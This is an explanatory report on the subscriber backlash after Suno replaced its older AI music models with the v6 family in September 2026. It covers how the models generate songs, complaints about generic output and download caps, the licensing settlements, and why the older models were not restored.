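# The subscriber backlash against Suno's v6 music models, September 2026

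## Suno, its models and the switch to v6

Suno is an AI music generator that turns a typed description of a song into finished recordings with singing, instruments and lyrics. On 9 September 2026 its maker, also called Suno, launched a new family of models, v6, and withdrew all its earlier models. Suno called v6 its best yet, but some paying subscribers thought the songs had become worse and asked for the old models back. Suno had changed the training data, model design and tuning at the same time, so even if the songs did get worse, the cause is hard to isolate.

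Mikey Shulman (the chief executive), Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg met at the financial technology company Kensho and founded Suno in 2022, according to Tianshi's *Suno* (2026), a company profile for Contrary Research. They first offered their music generator in mid-2023 as a bot on the chat platform Discord, and opened a website that December. By February 2026 Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Most users come to make music rather than listen to it, and 90 percent create something on any given day, Shulman said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman* (2026).

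### Making and keeping a song

In Simple mode, the user writes a sentence or two about the song they want. Advanced mode takes lyrics, a style description and uploaded audio, and has sliders for how unexpected the result may be and how closely it should follow the style description. In both modes, a request returns two songs for 10 credits. Suno's *v6 FAQ* confirms that this price did not change with the new models, although a prompt with many images or videos costs more.

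Subscribers get their credits monthly and can buy more if they run out. There are two paid plans, Pro and Premier:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits | Songs | Downloads since 3 September 2026 | v6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 50 a day | 10 a day | 7 in total | v6-mini |
| Pro | $10, or $8 if paid yearly | 2,500 a month | 500 a month | 20 a month | all three |
| Premier | $30, or $24 if paid yearly | 10,000 a month | 2,000 a month | 60 a month | all three |

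Premier also includes Suno Studio, a browser-based program for arranging and editing tracks, and downloads from Studio have no limit.

The download caps took effect only six days before v6 arrived. Until then, paying users could download songs without limit. Under the new terms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, subscribers must use a download on a song before they can release, sell or license it. A Pro subscriber who uses every credit makes 500 songs but can download only 20 of them without paying extra. Someone angry with Suno in mid-September could therefore have been objecting to the caps, the sound of v6, or both.

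### How the system makes a song

Suno does not publish the details of its models, but the general method is well documented, and Shulman has disclosed a fair amount about how Suno applies it. The Sequoia interview predates v6, so the description below covers the older models, and v6 may differ.

Given a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, Suno first uses language models to write the lyrics and expands "90s hip-hop" into a fuller set of style cues. It then sends the lyrics and cues to the music model.

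The hard part is generating the sound. Suno works with audio sampled 48,000 times a second, which comes to 8.64 million numbers for a three-minute song in a single channel. A model that predicted those numbers one by one would lose coherence almost at once. *Neural audio codecs*, a tutorial from the Paris research laboratory Kyutai, demonstrates the problem with speech sampled 16,000 times a second. The model could use only the previous 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, which is shorter than a word. It produced speech-like noise in a voice that kept changing, and took half an hour to generate ten seconds of it.

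The remedy is to compress the audio first. A neural audio codec has an encoder that turns each short stretch of sound into a compact code and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from the code. Engineers train the two together so that the output resembles the input. The codec also rounds each code to an entry in a fixed list. These entries are tokens, used as a text model uses words and word fragments. If compression cuts the number of steps a hundredfold, the three-minute song shrinks from 8.64 million steps to 86,400.

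Shulman's account is consistent with this. He told Sequoia Capital that the founders' early calculations put good music generation a couple of orders of magnitude out of reach, and that the breakthrough was a way to compress audio very efficiently. An earlier interview with him, Latent Space's *Making Transformers Sing*, is subtitled "Tokenizing audio to train a foundation model".

Once a song is a string of tokens, the model can treat it as a language model treats text. Write the tokens as x₁, x₂, … xₙ and the lyrics and style cues as c. The model assigns the whole song a probability by multiplying its predictions for each token in turn:

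P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

During training, the developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens of real recordings. To make a new song, the system draws a token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until the song ends. The same prompt can therefore produce different songs. The decoder then turns the tokens into sound.

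This token-by-token method is called autoregression. The main alternative, diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in stages. Suno chose autoregression because it wanted whole songs with vocals, at a time when most music technology produced clips of 10 or 12 seconds. The choice lowered sound quality. Shulman conceded that every competitor had crisper audio for a long time, and that people could recognise a Suno song by its poor sound within a second. According to the recording magazine Sound On Sound, Suno appears to have since combined the two methods, using autoregression for the song and diffusion to sharpen the audio.

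Suno also decided against building in any musical knowledge. The older models had no separate representation of voices and instruments and no list of the twelve notes of Western music. Shulman reasons that a model given those twelve notes could never produce any others. A model built without this knowledge therefore has no rules of harmony or arrangement, so its musical range has to come from its training recordings and any later tuning.

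Suno tunes its models with preference data because training on recordings teaches a model what music tends to sound like, but not which of two songs a listener would rather hear. Every request produces two songs, and Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it uses "signals" about which one the user preferred (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). It has also asked for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes for years, and its release notes, *What's New*, list a feature called Listen & Rank that gave users free credits for rating other people's clips. Suno uses this data in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

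Shulman puts more weight on this stage than on model size. He said Suno's models are fairly small, and that music has no right answers and no benchmarks to improve against. He also acknowledged that a new model can beat an old one by 10 or 15 percent in Suno's own preference tests, but that this margin may not match how much users like it after release.

### The models before v6

Until September 2026, subscribers picked a model from a menu. The dates and features below come mainly from Suno's release notes and the timeline on its help site, so the descriptions of improvements are the company's own.

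| Model | Release | What Suno said it brought |
|---|---|---|
| v2 | autumn 2023 | songs of up to 1 minute 20 seconds |
| v3 | spring 2024 | two-minute songs, better audio, more languages |
| v3.5 | summer 2024 | four-minute songs, better structure |
| v4 | November 2024 | better vocals, sharper lyrics |
| v4.5 | May 2025 | eight-minute songs, more genres, closer match to the prompt |
| v4.5+ | July 2025 | tools for adding vocals or instrumentals |
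| v5 | September 2025 | clearer audio, more natural voices |
| v5.5 | March 2026 | more expressive sound, personalisation |

Suno v5.5 had three personalisation features. Voices let subscribers use their own recorded voice to sing on their songs, Custom Models tuned v5.5 to at least six tracks from a user's own catalogue, and My Taste learned a user's favourite genres and moods. *Suno v5.5* (2026), Shulman's launch post, described these features as groundwork for the models Suno was preparing with the music industry.

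Sources differ slightly on which models the menu offered in its last months. In May 2026 Tianshi listed v3.5, v4, v4.5, v5 and v5.5 for paying users, and a version of v4.5 for everyone else. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which took its list from Suno's pricing page in June, included v4.5+ but not v3.5. According to both lists, subscribers could still make new songs with v4, a model from November 2024.

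Some had a reason to, because the models differed in sound as well as quality. When Suno offered only v2, v3 and v3.5, its *What does v3.5 mean?* invited users to try them all and described each as having its "own unique sound". Suno had also withdrawn models before v6. Its *Model Availability Update (Sept 11, 2025)* gave free users two to four weeks' notice that v2 and v3 were going, but those were at the old end of the range, whereas v6 replaced the whole range.

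### From the lawsuits to the launch

Suno replaced all its models because of a copyright case. In June 2024 Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group sued Suno, alleging that it had copied their recordings without permission to train its models. SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025) reports that the labels sought an injunction. Warner settled on 25 November 2025 and became Suno's partner, but Universal and Sony are still suing.

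Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, later gave a commercial reason for the choice. He argued that the industry should embrace a service that already has an audience and is willing to move to a licensed model, because if the service disappears, its users will go to an unlicensed one that the labels cannot reach (*Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*, Music Business Worldwide).

Warner Music Group's press release (2025) said of Suno's models, "When the new models launch in 2026, the current models will be deprecated." Suno's letter to its users that day, Shulman's *A new chapter in music creation* (2025), left this out. Shulman promised a new generation of models that would "surpass even v5" and assured users that they could go on creating songs the way they loved. A subscriber who read only the letter would have expected the old models to remain available alongside the new ones.

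In software, "deprecated" often means that a product still works but its maker advises against using it. But on 10 August 2026, a month before the launch, Suno wrote in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), "When the new models launch, all prior models will be retired."

None of these sentences states that Warner required the retirement, but later press reports do. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* says Suno agreed, as part of the settlement, to shut down its original model and build a new one with the labels. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* also describes the retirement as a commitment in the agreement. These reports are probably right, because the promise first appeared in the settlement announcement and covered the models at issue in Warner's lawsuit.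 But they are secondhand accounts of the contract and leave open whether it allows exceptions. If the obligation is as strict as they suggest, Suno could not simply bring back v5 when subscribers asked for it.

Two more partners joined in the last month. Suno announced a global deal with the music company BMG on 12 August, and Shulman's *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (2026) tied it to the coming launch. An agreement followed on 8 September with Believe, a French company that develops and distributes independent artists, and TuneCore, its service for musicians who release their own work. Believe had refused since April to distribute songs from Suno's existing models. Believe (2026) announced that music from participating artists and labels would go into the new models, and that songs users made with those models would become eligible for distribution through Believe and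 TuneCore. The switch therefore reopened a route to streaming services for subscribers who release their music.

Suno launched v6 the next day. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 from scratch, on different data from its predecessors, and would retire the older models the same day. In the launch post, *Introducing v6* (2026), Shulman described a more gradual change, writing that as v6 rolled out, "we will retire our previous models and move Suno entirely onto the v6 generation".

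### v6, v6-wild and v6-mini

The v6 release included three models, whereas earlier releases had mostly offered one new model at a time. Shulman describes v6, the flagship for Pro and Premier subscribers, as reliable and precise, with polished results in every genre, and suited to people who know what they want. The same subscribers get v6-wild, which he describes as less predictable and more varied, with "unexpected, textured and ambitious results". He suggests finding ideas with v6-wild and then refining them in v6. The third model, v6-mini, is faster and cheaper to run, and is the only one open to free users.

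Much of the launch post concerns editing. Users can now change part of a song without altering the rest by giving a plain instruction, such as adding a gospel choir to the chorus. They can also replace a single word of the lyrics. In one request, they can combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another, or take a riff from a given moment, isolate the guitar and build a beat around it. Prompts can include images and video as well as text and audio. In Simple mode, users no longer have to choose between tools such as Cover and Extend, because the system works out the steps from the request.

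Two other settings affect comparisons between v6 and earlier models. Max Mode costs extra credits, and Suno recommends it for songs over two minutes and for keeping vocals and style consistent. The Variety slider adds variation by rewriting the user's style prompt, and the user has full control of the wording only at zero. At any higher setting, a user who pastes in an old v5 prompt is giving v6 different instructions.

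Songs from the older models stay in users' libraries, and people can still play, share and rework them, but any new version comes from v6. Suno also moved custom models to v6 automatically. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* had told users in August that extensions, remixes and covers of existing songs would run on the new models, and that the results "may sound different from the original generation".

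## What subscribers said against v6

Subscribers complained that v6 made songs that were duller, though more cleanly recorded, and that Suno had taken away older models they preferred. There is little public evidence for these complaints. Press coverage of the launch focused on the licensing deals and editing tools, and the clearest first-hand criticism is one comment on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and vote on it. Other accounts of the backlash are second-hand or date from months before anyone outside Suno had heard v6.

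Some of the hostility also came from people who may never have used Suno. Three readers commented under Schmahl's *Suno v6*, a launch report for the music technology site Gearnews. They objected to AI music in general or to the labels' part in it, and none described hearing a v6 song. One wanted a studio assistant that would polish an existing demo without changing its structure.

### Generic songs

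The Product Hunt listing went up on 10 September, the day after the release. It drew 165 upvotes and five comments, according to Hunted.space (2026), a site that tracks launches there. One commenter had tried v6 on some old style prompts and reported that "the quality was great but music itself seemed a bit generic" compared with the previous models. They found v6-wild much more interesting but still rated v4.5 highest for creative composition, despite its lower fidelity. They welcomed the editing tools and planned to test more.

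People often conflate fidelity, the technical quality of the sound, with composition, but this mild comment separates them. The user thought v6 had better fidelity than v4.5 but complained about the composition. A song can have clear vocals and a full range of frequencies and still be predictable.

But "generic" can mean either that a song resembles much existing music or that v6's songs resemble one another, a loss of diversity. A listener can notice the first in a single song, but needs many songs from many prompts to establish the second. The commenter didn't give the number of songs or their genres, so the remark is better evidence of the first.

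Either fault would matter a lot to people who use Suno to find ideas. In an undated Product Hunt review, one user calls Suno an "ideation engine" that supplies unexpected pitch jumps, rhythms and counter-melodies, the best of which the user rebuilds with real instruments. Someone who works this way gains little from better fidelity and needs melodies that aren't predictable, so v6 could be a worse product for them even if it is the best-sounding model Suno has made.

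The complaint applies mainly to the flagship, since the same commenter liked v6-wild. The complaint also predates v6. Jack Righteous' *Suno v5.5 Review for Creators* had praised v5.5's personalisation features for helping users make songs that felt less generic.

### Muffled sound, soulless singing and altered prompts

A muffled recording is weak in the high frequencies, so cymbals and consonants sound less crisp. This would be a fault of fidelity, and the Product Hunt tester's experience is evidence against it. One person's good results do not rule out muffling in other genres or in longer songs, but the launch-week comments on Product Hunt give no reason to think the problem was widespread. The complaint would be fairly easy to check, because software can measure how much high-frequency energy a recording contains.

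"Soulless" is a complaint about expression, such as how a singer stresses a word, holds back or builds towards a chorus. A generated voice can be clear and in tune and still fail to move the listener. To support the complaint, a user would need to compare a particular v6 vocal with a similar one from an older model, and nobody in the Product Hunt comments did so. The fault is possible, but very little testimony supports it. It would also be harder to test for than muffling, because it depends on listeners' judgements.

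Subscribers also complained that old prompts no longer work as they did. This complaint has firmer support, because the Variety slider rewrites prompts unless the user sets it to zero. Roo Knows, a newsletter whose writer sells packs of Suno prompts, reported that a launch-day tester advised turning the slider off because the rewritten prompts were shorter and weaker than the originals.

This also weakens the evidence that v6's songs are generic. The Product Hunt tester was reusing old style prompts and did not mention the Variety slider. If it was on, the rewriting may have caused some of the blandness, and the same prompt with Variety at zero might have produced something closer to what they wanted.

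### The loss of v4.5

A second Product Hunt commenter read the comments under a video about v6 and concluded that "users hate the update and want 4.5 back". This is one person's impression, and the commenter gave no count. But the tester also preferred v4.5, a slightly surprising choice since Suno had released v5 and v5.5 after it.

Subscribers who preferred v4.5 could ignore those newer models until Suno removed v4.5 when v6 arrived. Some of the anger in September may therefore be about a change in Suno's music that began with v5. Someone who thinks v4.5 was better than every later model is not necessarily saying that v6 is worse than v5.5.

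Subscribers may also want an old model even if it isn't better in general. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits*, a page from a competing music generator, points out that a channel, a series or a client's music may rely on the sound of one model. A musician halfway through an album made with v4.5 cannot finish it with the same model, which is a loss even if v6 would win every blind comparison.

Roo Knows objected that Suno offered no rollback and no switch for older models. Another Product Hunt commenter guessed that models trained before the licensing deals had become awkward for Suno to keep running. That guess fits reports that Suno had agreed with Warner to retire those models.

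### Users who liked v6 or heard little difference

Not every early listener heard a decline. The newsletter Roo Knows describes launch-day notes by a Japanese reviewer who could not clearly tell v6 from v5.5. The reviewer thought v6-mini was surprisingly strong for a free model, but found about half of the v6-wild songs broken and unusable. This account is second-hand, and the newsletter's writer warns that it covers only one tester's sample.

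The reviewer and the Product Hunt tester disagree less about v6-wild than they seem to, because a model can produce more interesting songs and also fail more often. Each request returns two songs. If half of v6-wild's songs were unusable and failures were independent, a quarter of requests would produce no usable song, and a usable song would cost 10 credits on average instead of 5. A Pro subscriber could still make about 250 usable songs a month. Someone looking for ideas might accept that, but someone who wants a finished song on the first try would not.

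The warmest comment on Product Hunt came from a user who had loved Suno since its first version and was glad of the update, but who was reacting to the announcement and had not yet tried v6. Praise for the editing tools is better supported. The tester who found the songs generic called those tools a good thing, Schmahl singled out the sampling feature, and Roo Knows rates editing one section of a finished song as the biggest change to how people work. The praise for the tools and the criticism of the music may well both be right.

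### Complaints that began before the release

Many Suno users expected the licensed models to be worse long before they could hear them. After Suno settled with Warner in November 2025, dancingteeth, a writer who had recently worked at Mubert, collected online reactions for *Democratization vs. Copyright*, which reports that 71 percent of 383 Reddit comments were negative or concerned. The comments came from 229 users in eight threads. The most common fear, with 115 mentions, was "model lobotomy", the idea that training on a smaller, licensed collection of music would make the models less creative. Some users were already looking for a replacement and asked the Chinese company Alibaba to release an open music model.

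Roo Knows found a similar mood on Reddit while users waited for v6. Some worried that the rights holders' conditions would make v6 safer and duller. A few said they would cancel on the day it shipped, though they had not yet heard it.

Someone who has spent ten months expecting a bland model, and who knows that v6 is playing, is more likely to hear blandness. The later complaints may still be right, since these users had a plausible reason for their early fears. The strongest evidence would be complaints from people who did not expect a decline, or who did not know which model they were hearing.

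### Download caps and the September terms

Suno gave subscribers other reasons to be angry in the same weeks. On 10 August it announced caps of 20 downloads a month on Pro and 60 on Premier, which took effect on 3 September. The caps also cover songs made before that date, and unused downloads do not carry over. Each song counts as one download, no matter how many times or in what formats the user downloads it, and that includes its separate instrument and vocal tracks.

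The download cap was a serious change for subscribers with large libraries. Mubert gives the example of someone with 400 songs, who would need 20 months on Pro to download them all. The announcement gave subscribers 24 days to download their songs before the cap began. Anyone who missed that deadline had to wait, pay, or move to Premier.

The price of an extra download was hard to find. Mubert could not find one in Suno's help pages or announcement as late as 14 October. Roo Knows, however, had read it from the purchase screen on 3 September: $2.99 each, with no discount for packs of five or ten. At that price the rest of the 400 songs would cost a Pro subscriber $1,136.20 on top of the first month's fee. The newsletter also worked out what each plan would cost someone who pays monthly and does not use Studio's unlimited downloads:

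| Songs downloaded in a month | Total cost on Pro | Total cost on Premier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| 26 | $27.94 | $30.00 |
| 27 | $30.93 | $30.00 |
| 60 | $129.60 | $30.00 |
| 100 | $249.20 | $149.60 |

Annual subscribers had a particular grievance because they had paid in advance for a plan with unlimited downloads. Suno addressed their situation on its August help page, where it explained how to cancel but did not mention a refund.

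The new terms forbid users to record a song as it plays or copy it with a stream ripper, Music Business Worldwide reported. Both were obvious ways around the download caps, and Suno can suspend or close the account of anyone who uses them. Songs made by remixing another user's work remain barred from commercial use, even if a paying subscriber has used a download on them.

The terms covered more than downloads. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary, they required users to settle disputes by individual arbitration, with no jury trial or class action. Users who refused the terms had 30 days to close their accounts, the summary says, which put the deadline at about 3 October. Someone who closed an account in late September could therefore have been rejecting the terms and had no opinion of v6.

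A commenter on the Substack newsletter zinstrel objected to the permanent licence that users give Suno over their uploads and voices, which includes permission to train models on them. The commenter had read the terms with the help of an AI model and asked for corrections. According to the commenter, the licence was already in the previous year's terms, so it was not new in September. Customers also had reason to worry about a data breach, in which a hacker gained access to information on hundreds of thousands of them, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*.

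### How many subscribers might have left

The fact sheet that Schmahl used at the September launch still gave Suno's February figures of over 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue. These figures predate v6, so they don't show what subscribers did after its release.

If all of Suno's revenue came from subscriptions, the average subscriber paid $150 a year, or $12.50 a month. Losing one percent of subscribers would mean losing 20,000 people and about $3 million a year. If all 229 Reddit users in the dancingteeth count had been average subscribers and had cancelled, Suno would have lost about $34,000 a year, or roughly a hundredth of one percent of its revenue.

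Forum posts cannot reveal the rate either, because unhappy customers are more likely to post. Let u be the share of subscribers who are unhappy, and let k be how many times likelier an unhappy subscriber is to post than a contented one. If each person posts at most once, the share of negative posts is:

ku / (ku + 1 − u)

If both groups are equally likely to post, k is 1, and 71 percent negative posts would mean that 71 percent of subscribers are unhappy. If unhappy subscribers are 20 times likelier to post, k is 20, and the same 71 percent would mean that only 11 percent are unhappy. Nobody outside Suno knows k. Some people also post repeatedly, and others have never paid for Suno, which makes the share of unhappy subscribers even harder to estimate from real forums.

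Threats to cancel are also a poor predictor of cancellations. Suno's most vocal users are often very attached to it. In *Suno: Bad for Music, Bad for AI*, John P. Strohm, a musician and music-rights advocate, describes users of the r/SunoAI forum who claim to listen only to their own Suno songs. Such users have more reason to complain about a change and may find it harder to leave.

The caps also made it harder to leave. Subscribers who cancel can still play and share their songs on Suno, but can only download them within the free plan's limits. Someone with hundreds of songs still on the site might keep paying to download them despite disliking v6. Mubert notes that the terms preserve commercial rights in songs already downloaded on a paid plan, so subscribers who had downloaded their songs before September could leave more easily.

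Departures may also take a long time to appear in the figures. According to Apple's App Store listing for Suno, people who subscribe through Apple can turn off renewal but cannot cancel during a period they have paid for. Someone who bought an annual plan in August 2026 and turned off renewal in September would remain a subscriber until August 2027.

App ratings have a similar weakness. In June 2026 Suno's iPhone app averaged 4.9 out of 5 from 271,200 ratings, according to Marlvel.ai, an app-analysis service whose machine-written report listed login failures as the main complaint. Adding 5,000 one-star ratings would lower that average only to about 4.83. A steady score in the autumn would therefore be weak evidence of opinion about v6, and the text of reviews written after 9 September would be more informative.

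Even a clear fall in subscriptions would not show whether the sound of v6 or the caps had caused it. Suno could find out, because it knows which models its subscribers had been using. It could compare subscribers who had mostly used v4.5 with those who had already moved to v5.5, matching them by plan and download habits so that the caps would affect both groups about equally. If the v4.5 users cancelled more often from September on, but not before, the loss of their model would be the most likely reason.

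## Suno's defence of v6 and its answer to unhappy users

Suno made nearly all of its public case for v6 on launch day and the day after, when it was promoting the models and had no reviews to answer. Most subscribers had not yet tried them. Its best arguments are that v6 gives people more ways to ask for what they want and to repair a song that is nearly right. Suno also says the songs themselves are better, but it has given subscribers no evidence of this.

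### The case for v6

In the launch post, Shulman calls the v6 models Suno's "best yet" and describes them as faster, more expressive and higher quality. Brody told Axios much the same. The claims about quality and expressiveness contradict users' complaints about muffled sound and soulless singing, while nobody had complained about speed. Shulman offers no listening test, score or comparison with v5.5 to support his claims. He mentions weekly writing camps with artists and producers but does not report what they thought of v6.

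Suno praises every release this way. It introduced v5 as "the world's best music model" and v5.5 as its "best and most personal model yet". Zinstrel wrote in *What If We're Wrong About Suno?* that by August, people who used Suno every day were calling v5.5 a step backward on Discord and Reddit. So subscribers can learn very little from "best yet". The criticism of v5.5 also helps Suno a bit, because it shows that some heavy users were already unhappy with a new model before the licensed models existed.

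Shulman also claims that v6 understands more of the language musicians use, including terms for instrumentation, structure and mood. This matters a lot to users with a definite song in mind, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about generic songs, because a model can follow every instruction and still fill in the rest predictably. For example, the prompt "Slow country ballad, steel guitar, tired male voice" specifies the genre, an instrument and the singer, but leaves the melody and chords to the model.

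Many experienced users steer Suno with tags in square brackets, which mark a chorus or ask for a whispered verse. Crosley's independent prompting manual, *Suno Guide*, has long tables of these tags, compiled on v5.5 and earlier models. Suno has published no guidance on how v6 treats them, so Crosley advises testing each tag before building a song around it. Even if v6 is better at plain English, a subscriber's collection of reliable prompts may be much less useful than it was.

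Editing is the strongest part of Suno's case because it lets users fix a bad section without regenerating the whole song. Suppose a song has five sections, and each has a 70 percent chance of satisfying the user, independently of the others. All five will be good in only 17 percent of songs (0.7⁵), so a user who can't edit will need to generate about six songs on average to get a good one. With editing, the user starts with an average of 1.5 bad sections and needs about 1.4 attempts to fix each, so one song and two edits are usually enough. If v6 composed less well and each section had only a 60 percent chance of satisfying the user, one song and three or four edits would still usually be enough.

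The older models could already do much of this. Suno added a tool for replacing a section in October 2024 and a fuller song editor in June 2025. Crosley advised users of those models to allow two to five attempts for a clean replacement. With v6, users can describe the change instead of marking a stretch of the song, and can alter one word of the lyrics. This is more convenient, but a smaller advance than Suno implies in its launch post. It also does little for people who miss v4.5. If they edit a v4.5 song, v6 makes the new part, which may not match the music around it.

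Suno's remaining claims concern business. According to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*, the distribution deal with Believe and TuneCore covers every track made with the new models. For subscribers who release music, that could be worth more than any improvement in sound. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* also quotes Brody as saying that the partnership would earn money for Suno's partners from launch day. Labels and artists have reason to welcome that, but it doesn't help subscribers who find the songs dull.

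### The FAQ and the tutorial

Suno expected some people to prefer the older models, and its v6 FAQ, online by 10 September, addresses what they should do. Suno says it designed the v6 family to support all the ways people liked creating with past models, and links to a tutorial. The rest of the FAQ explains what users keep and lose.

Users lose access to every model before v6. DataNorth's *Suno launches v6, v6-wild and v6-mini* pointed out that the launch post gave no date for retiring the older models, but the FAQ describes the retirement as complete, without giving a reason. When Suno withdrew v2 and v3 from free users a year earlier, it said that newer models sounded better, ran faster and understood prompts better, and it asked people with active projects to move them beforehand.

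Users keep the songs they have already made, but v6 generates any new version. This helps people with finished work much more than those partway through an album.

Suno moves custom models to v6 automatically and calls this an upgrade. Its FAQ gives no way to decline. Subscribers who had tuned v5.5 on their own tracks until they liked the sound now have a different model customized with those tracks, and must check the results again.

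Custom models may still be the best way to recover some of an older sound. A subscriber could tune v6 on six of their favourite v4.5 songs. According to Crosley, Suno takes about two to five minutes to prepare a custom model. Such quick tuning probably changes v6 only slightly, so it might reproduce a typical voice or mix without restoring v4.5's style of composition. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

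Suno had not softened these answers by 25 November. Crosley read the help pages that day and quotes the same wording on the retirement, the Variety slider and Max Mode.

The tutorial is a YouTube video of 10 September called *Suno v6: How to Transition Your Workflow*. According to Crosley, its written description recommends starting with v6-wild and the Variety control. It also includes a warning: "The goal is not to make v6 behave exactly like an older model." Suno is more candid here than in the FAQ, where it promises to show "how to achieve the results of your favorite past models". Suno could defend both statements, since different settings might lead to an equally good song. But the video's warning is the more reliable guide for a subscriber who wants the particular sound of v4.5.

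The tutorial starts with v6-wild, which Suno's *Current Models* recommends to people who want a surprise, rather than with the flagship. Suno may have guessed that fans of the older models would find v6 too tame, which is roughly how the Product Hunt tester reacted. But Suno's *What's new in v6?* describes v6-wild as giving results that "push further from the prompt", so someone who wants an unexpected melody in exactly the style they asked for may not be happy with either model.

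### The Variety slider and Max Mode

Two of the controls in the FAQ could change what an unhappy subscriber hears. The Variety slider, which rewrites the style prompt, adds variety by changing the request. To see what this can and cannot fix, take something measurable about a song, such as its tempo, and call it X. Let s be the wording of the prompt after the slider has changed it. Over many songs, the variance of X, a measure of how widely it is spread, has two parts:

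Var(X) = E[Var(X | s)] + Var(E[X | s])

The first part is the average spread among songs made from identical wording, and the second is the spread between the averages for different wordings. The slider mainly increases the second. If v6 makes similar songs whenever the wording is the same, the slider doesn't change that. It spreads the user's requests over more wordings, so the songs will differ more, but partly because the user is no longer asking for the same thing.

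Users who find v6's songs too alike therefore have reason to raise Variety, but those whose old prompts no longer work should set it to zero. Someone trying to rescue a v4.5 prompt could easily make the results worse by following the tutorial's emphasis on Variety. Crosley notes that Suno explains only the zero setting, so users have to work out the rest of the scale by ear.

Suno says Max Mode is for when the user wants v6 "to spend more on getting it right". That presumably means using more computation, though Suno does not explain the phrase. It recommends the mode for songs over two minutes, consistent vocals, covers that should stay close to the original, and transferring one song's style to another.

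Most pop songs are longer than two minutes, so Suno is recommending the more expensive Max Mode for an ordinary song. The unchanged price of 10 credits applies only to the standard mode, and Suno does not give the price of Max Mode in the FAQ. If Max Mode cost twice as much, a Pro subscriber who used it for every song would get 250 songs a month instead of 500.

Max Mode might well help with a voice that drifts or a song that loses coherence in its third minute. There is less reason to expect it to help with blandness, since more effort may only make a predictable song more polished.

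### What Suno did in the following weeks

Suno released new features at a steady pace throughout the autumn. Its announcements, with Crosley's dates, were:

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 17 September | Better handling in Studio of MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound |
| 1 October | Speech, which makes a spoken recording together with its soundtrack |
| 5 October | Albums |
| 8 October | Better detection of the first beat in new clips, and other Studio tools |
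| 15 October | Shared workspaces, and custom models that can be shared and take twice the inputs |
| 28 October | A connector for making songs from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude |
| 29 October | Clearer clip settings and finer pitch control in Studio |
| 4 November | Songs that start from a MIDI file |
| 13 November | Suno Bridge, a link to the music program Ableton Live |
| 17 November | Visuals, which makes video clips and album art |

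None of these brought back an older model or promised a change to the sound of v6. As of 23 November, Suno's release notes contained no reply to the complaints and no offer of refunds or compensating credits. There is also no known public answer from Shulman or Brody. They or their staff may have replied to people on Discord or Reddit, so the lack of a known reply is weak evidence that Suno ignored the complaints.

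Suno may also have adjusted v6 without announcing it, so a song made in December may come from a slightly different version of v6 than one made in September. Users cannot inspect the model to check. When Suno gave subscribers an early version of v3 in 2024, it warned them that the model would change without notice.

Two of the autumn releases could help dissatisfied users, whatever Suno's motive. Custom models that learn from more songs may come closer to a subscriber's own sound. The MIDI feature, which worked only with v6-wild at launch, lets users supply the notes for the model to perform. Someone who finds v6's melodies generic can now write their own, although that may not satisfy people who use Suno to come up with melodies.

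Suno did respond publicly to complaints about Studio, writing on 29 October that many users had found the clip settings hard to find and read, and it moved them to a sidebar. The notes contain no comparable statement about v6. But a music model is much harder to change than a sidebar and might need new tuning or even new training, so the lack of an announced fix within 12 weeks is not good evidence that Suno was indifferent.

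By 25 November, Suno was also selling a more expensive plan, Platinum, which cost $120 a month and came with 15,000 credits and 120 downloads. Platinum subscribers got the same v6 models as Pro subscribers, and no published plan included v5.5.

### Why Suno could not easily restore an older model

Suno probably still has copies of v4.5 and v5.5, so restoring them may not be technically difficult. The legal problem is much harder, because restoring a model without Warner's consent could breach the settlement, if The Next Web is right about its terms.

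On 31 July 2026 a Munich court largely upheld claims against Suno by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Crosley reports that the case covered six works, and that the court found Suno's models had memorised them and could reproduce them recognisably. The judgment is not final. If a model itself contains copies of protected works, withdrawing it may help to end an infringement, though this is an inference from the ruling and not something Suno has said.

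Under the latest schedule in Universal and Sony's original US suit, the parties have until 20 August 2027 to ask the judge to decide the case without a trial. On 18 September 2026, nine days after Suno released v6, the two companies and their affiliates filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings.

US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the labels chose statutory damages and won on every recording in the second suit, and each recording counted as a separate work, the total would be between about $45 million and about $9 billion.

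Bringing back v5 would not multiply those figures, because the law sets them per work, not per copy. It could still hurt Suno in court. If Suno withdrew a model under a copyright settlement and then restored it because customers complained, Universal and Sony could argue that it knowingly infringed copyright. They could also cite the restored model when asking for an injunction. Both points are inference, but a cautious lawyer would probably raise them before Suno restored v5.

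Engadget links the models' retirement to the leak about Suno's scraping of YouTube and other services, and says the timing was no accident. That motive is plausible, but Suno promised to withdraw the models before the leak, so the leak can at most have strengthened an existing decision.

Suno also had commercial reasons not to bring back the old models. Believe has agreed to distribute songs from the new models but not the old ones, so if both were available again, Suno and its distributors would have to keep the two kinds of songs separate. Suno's partners might also earn less if subscribers went back to v5, depending on how the deals share revenue. Suno mentions none of these difficulties in its FAQ. If it had, subscribers would have known whether asking for v4.5 was worth their time.

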